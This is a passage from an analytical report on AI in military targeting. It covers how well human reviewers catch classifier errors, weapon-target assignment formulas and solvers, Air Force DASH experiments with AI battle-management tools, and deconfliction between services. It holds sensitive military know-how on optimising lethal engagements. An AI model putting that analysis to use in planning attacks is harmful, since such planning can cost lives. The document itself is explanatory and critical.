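| Hasty: misses 8 errors in 10, rejects 1 good one in 50 | 40 | 19 | 4.1% |
| Random: rejects 1 in 5 of everything | 40 | 190 | 5% |

The careful reviewers prevent 45 mistakes but reject 48 correct identifications. That trade-off is worthwhile when the target is a bunker, but when missiles are flying at a ship, a single wrong rejection could be catastrophic. For this reason, Hawley accepts a high level of automation against large missile attacks, despite his doubts about supervision.

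Improving the machine doesn't necessarily reduce the errors that get past human review. If its error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, but reviewers came to trust it so much that they missed 80 percent of its errors instead of 10 percent, undetected errors would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent of all cases. The evidence supports the claim that reviewers miss a larger share of errors as a machine becomes more reliable, but it doesn't establish how much larger.

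Hasty checks are much worse when targets are rare, because most of the contacts the classifier flags are then harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts near the strait, the classifier flagged about 59 boats, of which fewer than ten were hostile. Reviewers who missed eight in ten of the classifier's errors would approve about 40 harmless boats along with the hostile ones. Careful reviewers would still approve about five harmless boats.

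A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Two hasty reviewers working independently would miss 64 percent of errors, leaving undetected errors in 3.2 percent of all identifications. If the second reviewer trusts the first, that share stays at 4 percent. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add, as the crew of the Vincennes did. This can happen whenever people reinterpret the data instead of only accepting or rejecting a proposal.

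### What makes a check real

The strongest evidence is for giving human checkers independent information. This is the main lesson of the review by Romeo and Conti, and missing or unused independent information contributed to all three shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, the two batteries that tracked the F/A-18 reinforced each other's mistake, and the Vincennes crew had the right altitude but did not use it. A simple way to apply this to Maven would be to have some analysts label an image before they see the software's answer. No published trial seems to have tested this with working targeting staff.

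The evidence that more time helps is weaker. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because new radar data would have corrected the classification. But the three-point effect in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is small and can't be separated from the effect of task difficulty, and reading the altitude on the Vincennes would have taken only a second or two. More time helps if the reviewer uses it to look at something new, or if the situation is likely to become clearer.

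A person checking the machine obviously needs the authority to refuse, but there is hardly any direct evidence of how much that authority helps. Rogers had full authority to hold fire and did so at first, when the plane passed the range at which he had permission to engage. One officer on the ship suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody changed their mind. After Patriots shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' power to engage without its approval, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched no more missiles and faced no more attacks, so it is hard to tell whether the change worked.

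Records can show whether a check works, though nobody seems to have measured whether keeping them makes reviewers more careful. The Vincennes recorded its radar data, which is how investigators learned that Flight 655 had been climbing. The number of refusals alone is not enough to judge a targeting cell's check, since the random reviewers in the table refuse far more targets than the careful ones. A commander could add known errors to the queue, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone could order a strike, and count how many the reviewers caught. Such tests would also give staff practice at spotting false alarms, which the Patriot crew's training had neglected, according to the British inquiry.

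## How AI assigns shooters to targets

After the staff have identified and validated a target, someone has to choose who will attack it. For a single boat near the strait, that means picking the most suitable shooter from a list of aircraft, ships and batteries. The choice is much harder when several threats arrive together, because a shooter that engages one is not available for the others. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have published on it since at least 1958. It probably suits computers better than any other step in the kill chain, because so much of it is arithmetic.

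### Two shooters and two threats

Suppose that missiles are flying towards a group of ships. The staff give each threat a value, which reflects how much harm it could do, and estimate each shooter's chance of stopping it. The best assignment leaves the smallest total value still flying, on average. To find that total for any plan, multiply each threat's value by its chance of surviving every shot assigned to it, then add up the results. In a form equivalent to the one in Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues' *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026), the problem is to

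minimise Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ)

where *V*ⱼ is the value of threat *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that shooter *i* stops threat *j*. The term *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if shooter *i* fires at threat *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol Σ means adding over all the threats, and ∏ means multiplying over all the shooters. In the basic version, each shooter fires once, and the success of one shot has no effect on the chances of another.

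In an invented example, a fighter and a ship face two threats worth 10 and 6. The fighter has a 0.8 chance of stopping the first threat and a 0.7 chance of stopping the second. The ship's chances are 0.7 and 0.2. Assigning each shooter to one threat gives four possible plans.

| Fighter fires at | Ship fires at | Value left | Value saved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | First threat | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.6 | 9.4 |
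| First threat | Second threat | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Second threat | First threat | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Second threat | Second threat | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 11.4 | 4.6 |

Picking the best single shot each time, as an officer in a hurry might, can produce a worse overall plan. The best first shot is for the fighter to fire at the first threat, which saves 8. The ship can then add 1.4 by firing at the same threat or 1.2 by firing at the other, so both shooters fire at the first threat and the plan saves 9.4. In the best plan, the fighter fires at the second threat, which the ship would probably miss, and the ship fires at the first. This saves 11.2, about a fifth more. Staff could make the same mistake with a ranked list of shooters for one target, like the one Maven produces, if they took the top entry for each target in turn.

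The ship's shot at the first threat is worth 7 if the fighter goes elsewhere, but only 1.4 if the fighter has fired at that threat too, because the fighter has probably destroyed it already. Since the value of each shot can depend on the others, whole plans have to be compared, and the number of plans grows very quickly. Ten shooters can be assigned to ten threats in 10^10, or 10 billion, ways. A computer testing a million of these every second would need almost three hours to test them all. With 20 shooters and 20 threats, a computer testing a billion a second would need more than three billion years. The problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

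### How software finds a good plan

One way software avoids testing every plan is by using heuristics, rules of thumb that find a good plan without proving that it is the best. The simplest heuristic picks the best single shot each time. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) develops a better one for units that have no central computer to direct them. Each ship or aircraft calculates how much each possible change to its own weapon assignments would improve the overall plan, and sends these gains to the others as bids. Every unit sorts the combined list in the same way and accepts the highest bid. It then deletes all other bids that involve the same weapon or the same targets, accepts the highest one left, and continues down the list. The units bid again from the new plan until no single change would improve it.

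Mammadov and colleagues prove that the total gain from the accepted bids is the sum of their individual gains, so the units can make many changes in one round. That reduces radio traffic, which an enemy could use to locate the units. However, each unit has to wait for all the others' bids before it can start sorting, so one jammed ship could hold up the rest.

For the fighter and the ship, this method finds a plan that saves 9.2 in the first round, 9.4 in the second and 11.2 in the third, where it stops. But it can also stop before it reaches the best plan. If the ship's chance against the second threat were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the first round would send the fighter at the first threat and the ship at the second, saving 9.8. Moving either of them alone would save less, so the method would stop there, although swapping their targets would still save 11.2.

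Exact methods, which run until they have proved that no better plan exists, now look practical for large versions of the basic problem. On a desktop computer, the fastest program that Pytlak and colleagues tested matched 400 weapons to 400 targets in about half a second, and 10,000 to 10,000 in about three minutes. Mammadov and colleagues are more pessimistic, and consider exact methods impractical for large, realistic problems because the computing time grows exponentially.

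The program, which builds on earlier work by Bertsimas and others, treats a group of shooters firing at one target as a single option. There are far too many possible groups to list, so it starts with a few sensible ones and finds the best combination of those. It uses that solution to score each shooter by how useful the shooter would be elsewhere. It then searches for a new group that would reduce the surviving value by more than the sum of its members' scores, adds it to the list and solves the problem again. When no such group is left, the program checks whether the solution splits any shooter between two targets and, if so, tries the alternatives separately.

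The calculation takes longer when there are more weapons than targets. With 5,000 targets, the program took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons but almost 20 minutes for 7,500.

Pytlak and colleagues also simulate firing in three rounds. The program plans all three but orders only the first, checks which targets have survived, and plans again. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, this roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets compared with firing everything at once. About 40 targets survived either way, but those left after firing in rounds were less valuable. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, firing in rounds made almost no difference, presumably because there were hardly any spare shots to redirect. The simulation favors the defender, who knows exactly which targets have survived, faces no new ones and always has time for three rounds. A ship's crew with a minute and a half before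 impact might not have time for a second round.

Learned methods train a program on simulated battles until it can estimate how well a battle is likely to go from any given position. Unlike the basic formula, they can address how many interceptors to keep for the next attack. Pytlak and colleagues cite earlier results in which such programs took several hours on problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. Those programs were solving a harder problem, so the comparison with half a second is not entirely fair. But there seems little reason to prefer learned methods to an exact method for choosing shooters against threats already in sight.

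Language models are the newest approach. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, to assign shooters to targets. At regular intervals, the simulation sent the model the distances and closing speeds, the time each threat needed to reach its destination, the priorities and the previous assignment. The model had to return a row of ten target numbers. A program checked that the row was valid, queried the model again if it wasn't, and switched to a conventional solver after repeated failures.

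Ten interceptors stopped all ten threats in this simulation, and the conventional methods performed about equally well. The model took one or two seconds per answer, while Pytlak and colleagues' solver needs about 0.004 seconds for a problem of that size. The test was also easy, because the threats did not manoeuvre and the published procedure starts with an assignment from a conventional solver, with instructions for the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A model that repeated the same assignment every time might have done just as well.

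Autenrieb and Ostermann see the advantage of a language model as its ability to take priorities described in words, whereas conventional solvers need somebody to decide in advance how much distance should count against urgency. They suggest combining the two in future. For example, a language model could turn a commander's wishes into values and limits, a person could check these, and an exact solver could then assign shooters to targets. Nobody has shown yet that this works better in battle.

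### What the staff have to supply

Since an exact solver can find the best plan quickly, the result depends mainly on the numbers people give it. Suppose rough seas reduce the ship's chance of stopping the first threat from 0.7 to 0.4, but nobody updates the figure. Using the old figure, the solver still assigns the ship to the first threat and the fighter to the second. That plan now saves only 8.2, while sending both at the first threat would save 8.8 and swapping the two assignments would save 9.2.

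The values assigned to the threats matter as much as the probabilities. If the staff valued the second threat at 3 instead of 6, the best plan would be to send both shooters at the first. No measurement can settle whether a missile heading for a tanker should count half as much as one heading for a destroyer. A commander who sets those values beforehand has made an important part of the decision, even if software then picks the shooters in a fraction of a second. If a programmer set the values, the commander may not know that someone has already made that part of the decision.

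The basic formula also uses up every weapon, which Pytlak and colleagues acknowledge nobody does in practice. Mammadov and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each shot. Once the fighter has fired at the first threat, for example, the ship can save at most another 1.4, so it should hold its fire if the penalty for using a missile is 2. Designers could add a penalty for expected harm to civilians in the same way, but they would have to put a number on that harm. The formula also assumes that every target is hostile and lawful to attack, so it would assign a shooter to a misidentified fishing boat just as it would to an attack craft.

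### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Real assignments usually involve more than one shot. A battle manager, the officer or enlisted specialist who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight, may need two kinds of weapon on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools for this work in Las Vegas, in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

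The Air Force's experiments follow a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Each decision feeds into the next. The Air Force says "effectors" instead of "shooters" because the word also covers jammers, cyber tools and anything else that can act against a target.

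| Event | Function tested | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Decides which actions are possible, permissible and desirable |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match effectors | Ranks the weapons or other capabilities available for a target |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Adds the supporting forces, routes and timing |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Goes from a possible target to a set of plans |
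| DASH, reported September 2026 | Not named | Perhaps positions forces and keeps them supplied |

In each of the early sprints, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools while software developers watched. The developers then wrote a tool, adjusted it with the battle managers' advice, and tested it in similar scenarios (DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025)). This is a good way to develop software, but it makes comparing the new tools with the usual ones slightly unfair, since the crews had more practice by the time they used the new ones.

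DASH-1 tested a function closer to target validation, since it includes deciding whether an action is permissible. It did not test shooter assignment. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Air Force's account, reports that people using the software took on average a seventh of the time to reach a decision, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software made about as many errors as people did. The account does not give the error rate or describe any of the errors, and both would matter a great deal for a function so close to validation.

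In DASH-2, people came up with three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools came up with ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of their plans were not viable because of subtle faults, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Someone checking the plans might well miss a fault like this, though they would immediately spot an obvious one, such as a tank assigned to an air mission.

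The tools in DASH-2 were probably ranking weapons for each target, without working out everything a full course of action needs. The official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), names the function as "match effectors". DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, uses the same name in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude instead called the tools' plans courses of action, which would make DASH-2 a test of the same function as DASH-3.

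The release also gave a more favourable account than Claude did. It rated the software as accurate as people and did not mention unworkable plans, though it did report that one company's recommendations were about 70 percent valid and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, and nobody has explained how that relates to Claude's figures.

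Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No battle manager will read 300 options, so the quality of the few at the top of the list matters most. If 70 percent of the options were valid, about 90 of the 300 would not work. These would do the most harm near the top of the list, but the Air Force has published no figures on where the invalid options ranked.

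The software could choose from Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools as well as aircraft. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that this made him think of options he would otherwise have missed, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Such software is most useful when it suggests options outside a battle manager's experience, but those are also the options the battle manager is least able to judge.

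### The 97 percent result

Supporters are most likely to cite the DASH-3 sprint, because the software beat people on both quality and speed. The best tool took less than a minute to produce plans that were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output).

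Ohlund qualified the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the companies had no access to classified networks, everybody worked with unclassified approximations of the data that battle managers normally use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and statistics, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

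The winning software's developers had also cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written instructions beforehand. A headquarters in a war would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused mistakes in earlier sprints when the Air Force failed to give the software weather data. The organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

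The comparison is also between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance, so luck could account for part of the gap. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it assessed, which makes it hard to say how much. Suppose all seven tools were 90 percent reliable and the assessors looked at 30 plans from each. The best of the seven would then score 97 percent or higher about three times in four. The software's advantage in this experiment was probably real, since even 90 percent would be far better than 48, but 97 percent is a poor estimate of what a commander should expect from such a tool.

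Some of these qualifications favour the software. In a war fought across services, staff really would face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. The companies also had little time to write their tools. But the published results do not show whether people or software would do better at planning a routine airstrike with familiar aircraft. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps needed to produce a plan that forces can carry out.

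The figures also don't cover the arrangement the Air Force wants, in which a person chooses among the software's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. A useful further measure would be how often the finished plans worked after people had corrected them. AFCEA's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain* reports that the same battle laboratory tested Maven's recommendations alongside operators' own courses of action in June 2025. The results do not appear to be public.

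### Joining the steps together

The Air Force connected tools from three companies in May 2026, at an event called MASH. One tool identified what could be done about a target, another matched effectors to it, and the third turned the matches into courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Members of the Space Force worked beside Air Force battle managers for the first time.

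Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time (Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). This is one officer's impression after a week of practice, but it may be the most useful speed figure from the series because it covers a complete tasking. Each one still took about ten minutes. A gain of five or six times is large but far below 400 times. Amdahl's law would predict this smaller gain if the software finished its part almost instantly and people still had to read, choose and coordinate.

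No accuracy figures have followed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends matched the earlier successes. Accuracy matters more when tools depend on one another, because an error in one tool's output carries into the next. If three tools were each right 97 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91 percent of the time. Over all 13 steps, that would fall to 67 percent unless somebody caught the mistakes.

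MASH also did not change who has the authority to order operations. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation, only prepare options for a commander who can.

Another sprint followed in the summer, reported on 9 September in Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The Air Force's account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes problems without a perfect answer, where the crew had to weigh one risk against another. This made the sprint more realistic than earlier ones, but the account gives no figures for speed or accuracy and does not name the function the sprint covered. It may have been "posture and sustain assets", which the Air Force had tentatively scheduled as the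 subject of a sprint from 13 to 23 July, according to a copy of the tender in Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026). If so, the sprint was about having forces in the right place and ready, not choosing which of them should fire.

### Ten plans to check

Plans that are each 97 percent likely to be viable still need a good deal of checking. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten plans in a batch are viable is 74 percent (0.97^10), so about one batch in four would contain at least one plan that does not work.

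| Chance that each plan is viable | Chance that all ten are | Plans expected to fail in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% (best tool in DASH-3) | 74% | 30 |
| 90% | 35% | 100 |
| 70% (one company in DASH-2, before correction) | 3% | 300 |
| 48% (people in DASH-3) | Less than 0.1% | 520 |

How much this matters depends on how the commander uses the plans. If the ten plans are alternatives for a single target, the commander will carry out only one, and one picked at random has a 3 percent chance of being bad. If they are for ten different targets and the commander approves them all, the chance that at least one attack will go wrong is 26 percent. A force that struck 1,000 targets a day with such plans would have about 30 failures a day, some of which could leave an aircraft without fuel or an incoming missile with nobody firing at it.

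However, the plans would probably not fail independently, because ten plans from one tool rely on the same data. If the weather report is wrong, all ten may include the wrong sensor. In the extreme case, either all ten work or none do. The chance that all are viable then goes back up to 97 percent, but the other nine plans are useless as a backup when the first one fails. A commander who wants real alternatives would do better to get some from a different tool with different data, or from people.

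Checking can also use up much of the time that the software saves. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans from DASH-2, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 that people needed to write three plans themselves. Checking only the top three would take six minutes, which would still save a lot of time if the ranking is good. A second program could check fuel, range and weather in seconds, preferably using its own data, and leave the officer to consider whether the plan fits the commander's aim and whether friendly aircraft are in the way.

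Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, so people who wrote viable plans only 48 percent of the time may still be good at spotting the 3 percent of AI plans that fail. The published DASH results don't measure this, but researchers could easily test it by mixing known bad plans in with good ones.

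## Keeping air and surface engagements from colliding

A workable plan can still send a rocket through the path of another service's aircraft. Before anyone fires, someone has to find out where everyone else is and get the right commanders to agree. Supporters argue for speed and critics worry about checking, but a third view is that coordination between services limits the speed of the kill chain more than recognition or planning does.

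The best support for this view comes from GAO, whose auditors interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a specialty such as transport. At least eight of those commands had their own data-sharing projects in addition to the services' projects. Analysts in operations centers were still retyping data from one system into another. CJADC2 originally aimed to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the Pentagon listed 12 functions for the connected systems, such as tracking targets continuously and generating courses of action. The word "deconfliction" does not appear in GAO's summary of the 12.

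Better connections would not settle who may order the attack. The crew of the Navy patrol aircraft near the strait might see that the Army battery on the coast is the best unit to attack the armed boat, but they can't order it to fire. Colonel Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the same limit applies to the space and cyber options in the MASH experiment.

GAO's evidence does not prove the third view, because the auditors timed none of the steps. Officials told them that moving data between classification levels caused some of the largest delays in data sharing, but nobody compared those delays with the time validation takes. Central Command also reported that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing and processing tools from a Pentagon experiment. That supports the idea that sharing data saves time. It also shows that one headquarters can speed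 up a great deal without waiting for the other services, which gives it many more engagements to keep apart.

Since GAO's April 2025 report, the Pentagon has done more to connect the services. Later that year, the Air Force took over the Joint Fires Network, a shared targeting system first built for the Pacific. In February 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced "Ringleader", a series of exercises to test whether the Air Force and Space Force can combine live data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. Meink said it is "fairly easy to track one thing" but hard to do so "at speed and scale", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New 'Ringleader' Exercise Series to Test DAF Battle Network*.

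### Four kinds of conflict

A rocket fired at a boat can hit a friendly aircraft. The patrol aircraft that found the boat is probably still circling nearby, so it is the aircraft most at risk if the battery fires. The rocket passes through many altitudes as it climbs and descends, so telling the pilot to fly a little higher may not be enough.

Ships sometimes fire at returning friendly aircraft. A jet approaching its carrier descends towards the fleet, as an attacker might, and is most likely to do so just after a raid, when the enemy is shooting back.

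Without coordination, the battery and a destroyer may both attack the boat, each unaware that the other is doing so. Commanders sometimes want two shots at a dangerous target, but here nobody has decided that a second shot is worth taking, and the destroyer may have no missile left for the next boat.

The software can also record one object as two tracks. Suppose a fighter reports its own position over a data link while a ship's radar detects the same fighter half a mile from that position. If the software doesn't merge the reports, the crew sees a friendly aircraft with an unknown one beside it, and could fire at the "unknown" aircraft while believing the friendly one is safe. Merging reports too readily is also dangerous, because the software could mistake a missile flying close to the fighter for the fighter itself and show only the friendly track.

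### The ordinary remedies

Militaries developed ways of preventing these conflicts long before they had AI. Most of them keep forces apart in space or time.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved airspace | Aircraft stay out of a block of sky for a set period while rockets or shells pass through | It closes more sky, for longer, than one rocket needs |
| Kill box | Aircraft may attack surface targets inside a marked area without clearing each attack with other commanders | Friendly ground troops must stay out unless a no-fire area protects them |
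| Engagement zones | Fighters deal with air threats in one zone, and missiles from ships or the ground do so in another | A friendly aircraft that strays into the missile zone is in danger |
| Friend-or-foe signals | A coded radio query triggers a coded reply from a friendly aircraft | A broken transponder makes a friend look unknown |
| One coordinating authority | A single commander controls the airspace plan or the air defences for everyone | The commander may be overloaded or badly informed |

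A kill box is an area where forces can attack targets without coordinating each attack. Aircrews still have to identify the target, consider harm to civilians and follow the rules of engagement. Planners usually draw kill boxes on a grid of latitude and longitude, and can divide a square into smaller boxes with different permissions. A "blue" box allows attacks from the air, and a "purple" box also lets surface commanders fire into it. This makes more weapons available, but somebody has to keep the shells and the aircraft apart.

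Pilots need a second check when an aircraft does not answer a friend-or-foe query. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot explains that a pilot on air defence duty first queries a distant aircraft and, if it gives no friendly code, flies close enough to look at it. He adds that a missing reply does not justify an attack unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent. A ship's crew with a missile a minute and a half away has no time for the visual check that a fighter pilot may be able to make.

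These measures are crude, but a pilot who knows the boundaries of a closed block of airspace can stay out of it even if every radio fails. They also cause delays, because a battery may have to wait for aircraft to leave, and aircraft may have to fly around a block that nobody is firing through.

### Why faster chains conflict more often

If faster decisions let a staff start more engagements per hour, more of them will be under way at once, because the rockets and aircraft still spend as long in the air. The average number under way equals the number started per hour multiplied by the hours each one lasts.

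If *n* engagements are under way, each could conflict with any of the *n* − 1 others, so the number of pairs to check is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, with each pair counted once. The table is based on two illustrative assumptions, that each engagement uses the airspace for 15 minutes and that one pair in 1,000 would conflict if nobody intervened.

| Engagements started per hour | Under way at once | Pairs to check | Chance of at least one conflict |
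|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 1% |
| 40 | 10 | 45 | 4% |
| 400 | 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

Ten engagements form 45 pairs to check for conflicts, and 100 engagements form 4,950. At ten seconds per pair, a person could check 45 pairs in seven and a half minutes but would need almost 14 hours to check 4,950.

The growth matters most when each service speeds up its own kill chain separately. Suppose four services have 25 engagements each. Each service can check the 300 pairs among its own engagements, for a total of 1,200. The other 3,750 pairs, about three-quarters of all pairs, each involve two services, and neither service can check them without the other's plans.

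Warning of a planned shot also has to reach the other service before the shot lands. Suppose the warning takes 20 minutes to arrive, about as long as the manual relay in Korea. In a 60-minute kill chain, a warning sent at the start would leave the other service 40 minutes to object. If software shortened the chain to 15 minutes but didn't speed up the relay, the rocket would land at least five minutes before the warning arrived.

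The formula overstates the danger in a large theatre, because a rocket fired in one country cannot hit an aircraft 500 miles away, and a simple filter can dismiss most such pairs. It can dismiss fewer in a narrow strait full of ships, drones and aircraft. Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation and might reach 5,000 with advanced AI. Not every processed target leads to an attack, but if each one did and each attack took 15 minutes, usually at most one attack would be under way at the lower rate. At the higher rate there would be about 52, which form some 1,300 pairs.

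### What software can do

A computer can easily check thousands of pairs of one aircraft and one rocket. For each pair, the software estimates where both will be at each moment and predicts a conflict if they would come closer than a safety margin.

In an invented example, a fighter flying at 480 knots is 24 nautical miles, or three minutes, from the point where its route crosses a rocket's path. The battery plans to fire in two and a half minutes, and the rocket needs 30 seconds to reach that point, so the two would collide. If the battery waits one more minute, the fighter will be eight nautical miles past the crossing when the rocket arrives. Software can propose that delay, or a different route for the fighter, and check the change against all the other engagements before anyone accepts it. An officer using reserved airspace might instead close the whole area for 20 minutes.

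All of this depends on the military sharing the rocket's path by machine, which the Marine Corps practised in March 2026. Its Project Dynamis develops AI-enabled battle management through a series of short exercises. In the fifth, Marines joined soldiers of the Army's 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado. An Army special forces group passed targeting data from a commercial network, across classification levels and through the division's systems, to a Marine weapons platform. The Marines then shared the flight paths of munitions from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, with Marine Corps, Navy and Army systems. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), this cut airspace deconfliction time by "up to 80%".

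The Marines gave no baseline for the 80 percent cut, and going from 30 minutes to six would matter much more than going from five minutes to one. "Up to" also suggests that 80 percent was the best result, not the average. If the figure applied to the 60-minute example, deconfliction would fall from 15 minutes to three, which would save more time than instantaneous shooter assignment. But the long-range precision fires at Fort Carson were simulated, so there was probably no rocket in the air. The Marines' account also doesn't list Air Force systems among those that received the flight paths, although Air Force jets would often be among the aircraft in the way.

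It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from AI, because the Marines credit a shared data network and "AI-workflows" together. As with the message translation that Flick describes, most of the time saved may have come from sending the path to other systems automatically.

The Air Force worked on a related problem in November 2025 at Capstone 2025, an experiment in Nevada. The squadron that ran it had first connected Maven to the Air Force's mobile battle-management kit at a live exercise the previous December, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force is experimenting with AI-enabled tech for battle management* (2025). The kit fuses hundreds of data feeds into a single air picture. At Capstone, the squadron aligned the types of data that the Marines, Army and Air Force pass within Maven. It also enabled Maven to receive J-series messages, the standard format in which tactical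 units exchange tracks and orders. In DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, called this a significant advance.

Receiving those messages is useful because a targeting cell that can see the positions in them is less likely to plan a rocket's path through a friendly aircraft. But the pilot also needs to know about the rocket, and the published accounts do not describe Maven sending its plans back in the same format.

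Capstone also tested replanning. The crews repeated one scenario for five days while the organisers added bad weather, closed air bases and weapons shortages. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that the software tracked more than 500 friendly assets and the teams generated over 300 new plans. Operators noticed early on that a tool called Maverick was making poor targeting recommendations, and they improved its output by changing what it prioritised. Henley does not say how many conflicts the software found or missed, which would be the most useful measure for deconfliction.

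### What better software cannot fix

Software cannot check an engagement it has no data on. If it has data on 90 of 100 engagements, it can compare 4,005 pairs but will miss the other 945, almost one in five, and the screen may still show no conflicts. Old data cause a similar problem. A fighter flying at 480 knots will have moved four nautical miles since a report that is 30 seconds old, so the software has to allow a wide margin or risk being wrong. A good display would show the age of each report as well as the aircraft's position.

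Incompatible formats are easier to fix, as the message-translation software in Korea shows, but GAO found that contractors' proprietary designs and interfaces often hinder this. Capstone exposed a gap between the Army's firing solutions and the Air Force's targeting tools, and the Navy took part only from inside the laboratory, with no datalink to its own units. If every service used Maven, they would have fewer formats to reconcile, but officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared becoming locked in to a single AI software supplier that would be expensive to leave.

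Classification is a harder barrier because people impose it deliberately. Officials described a secret database that is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but is labeled off-limits to all foreigners. Missing agreements between allies can also block sharing. The United States may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on the same network if they have no agreement with each other.

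Project Dynamis showed that data can cross classification levels when someone has authorised it. GAO's complaint is mainly about that authorisation, since the military departments can classify data but cannot approve the necessary transfers themselves. Deconfliction can partly avoid this problem, because an ally does not need to know that a secret aircraft is heading for a particular target. Publishing which block of airspace is closed, and when, may be enough, though an observant ally or a spy could learn something from that too.

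Jamming can cut the links altogether. Reserved airspace and engagement zones still work without them if everyone received the boundaries beforehand. A force that saves time by coordinating each shot over a network therefore needs to keep these slower measures ready, and its crews have to notice when the network has failed.

The last obstacle is settling who has the authority to choose between missions. Software may calculate that delaying the rocket by a minute or rerouting the fighter would prevent a collision. The delay might let an enemy launcher escape, and the detour might leave the fighter short of fuel. Someone has to decide whose mission matters more, but the battery commander and the air controller may report to different generals. Commanders can settle some of these cases in advance, for example with a rule that rockets wait up to two minutes unless the target is about to fire.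 Without such a rule, the two headquarters may argue for ten minutes even if the software produces its answer in a fraction of a second.

### How the Gettysburg shot down its own jet

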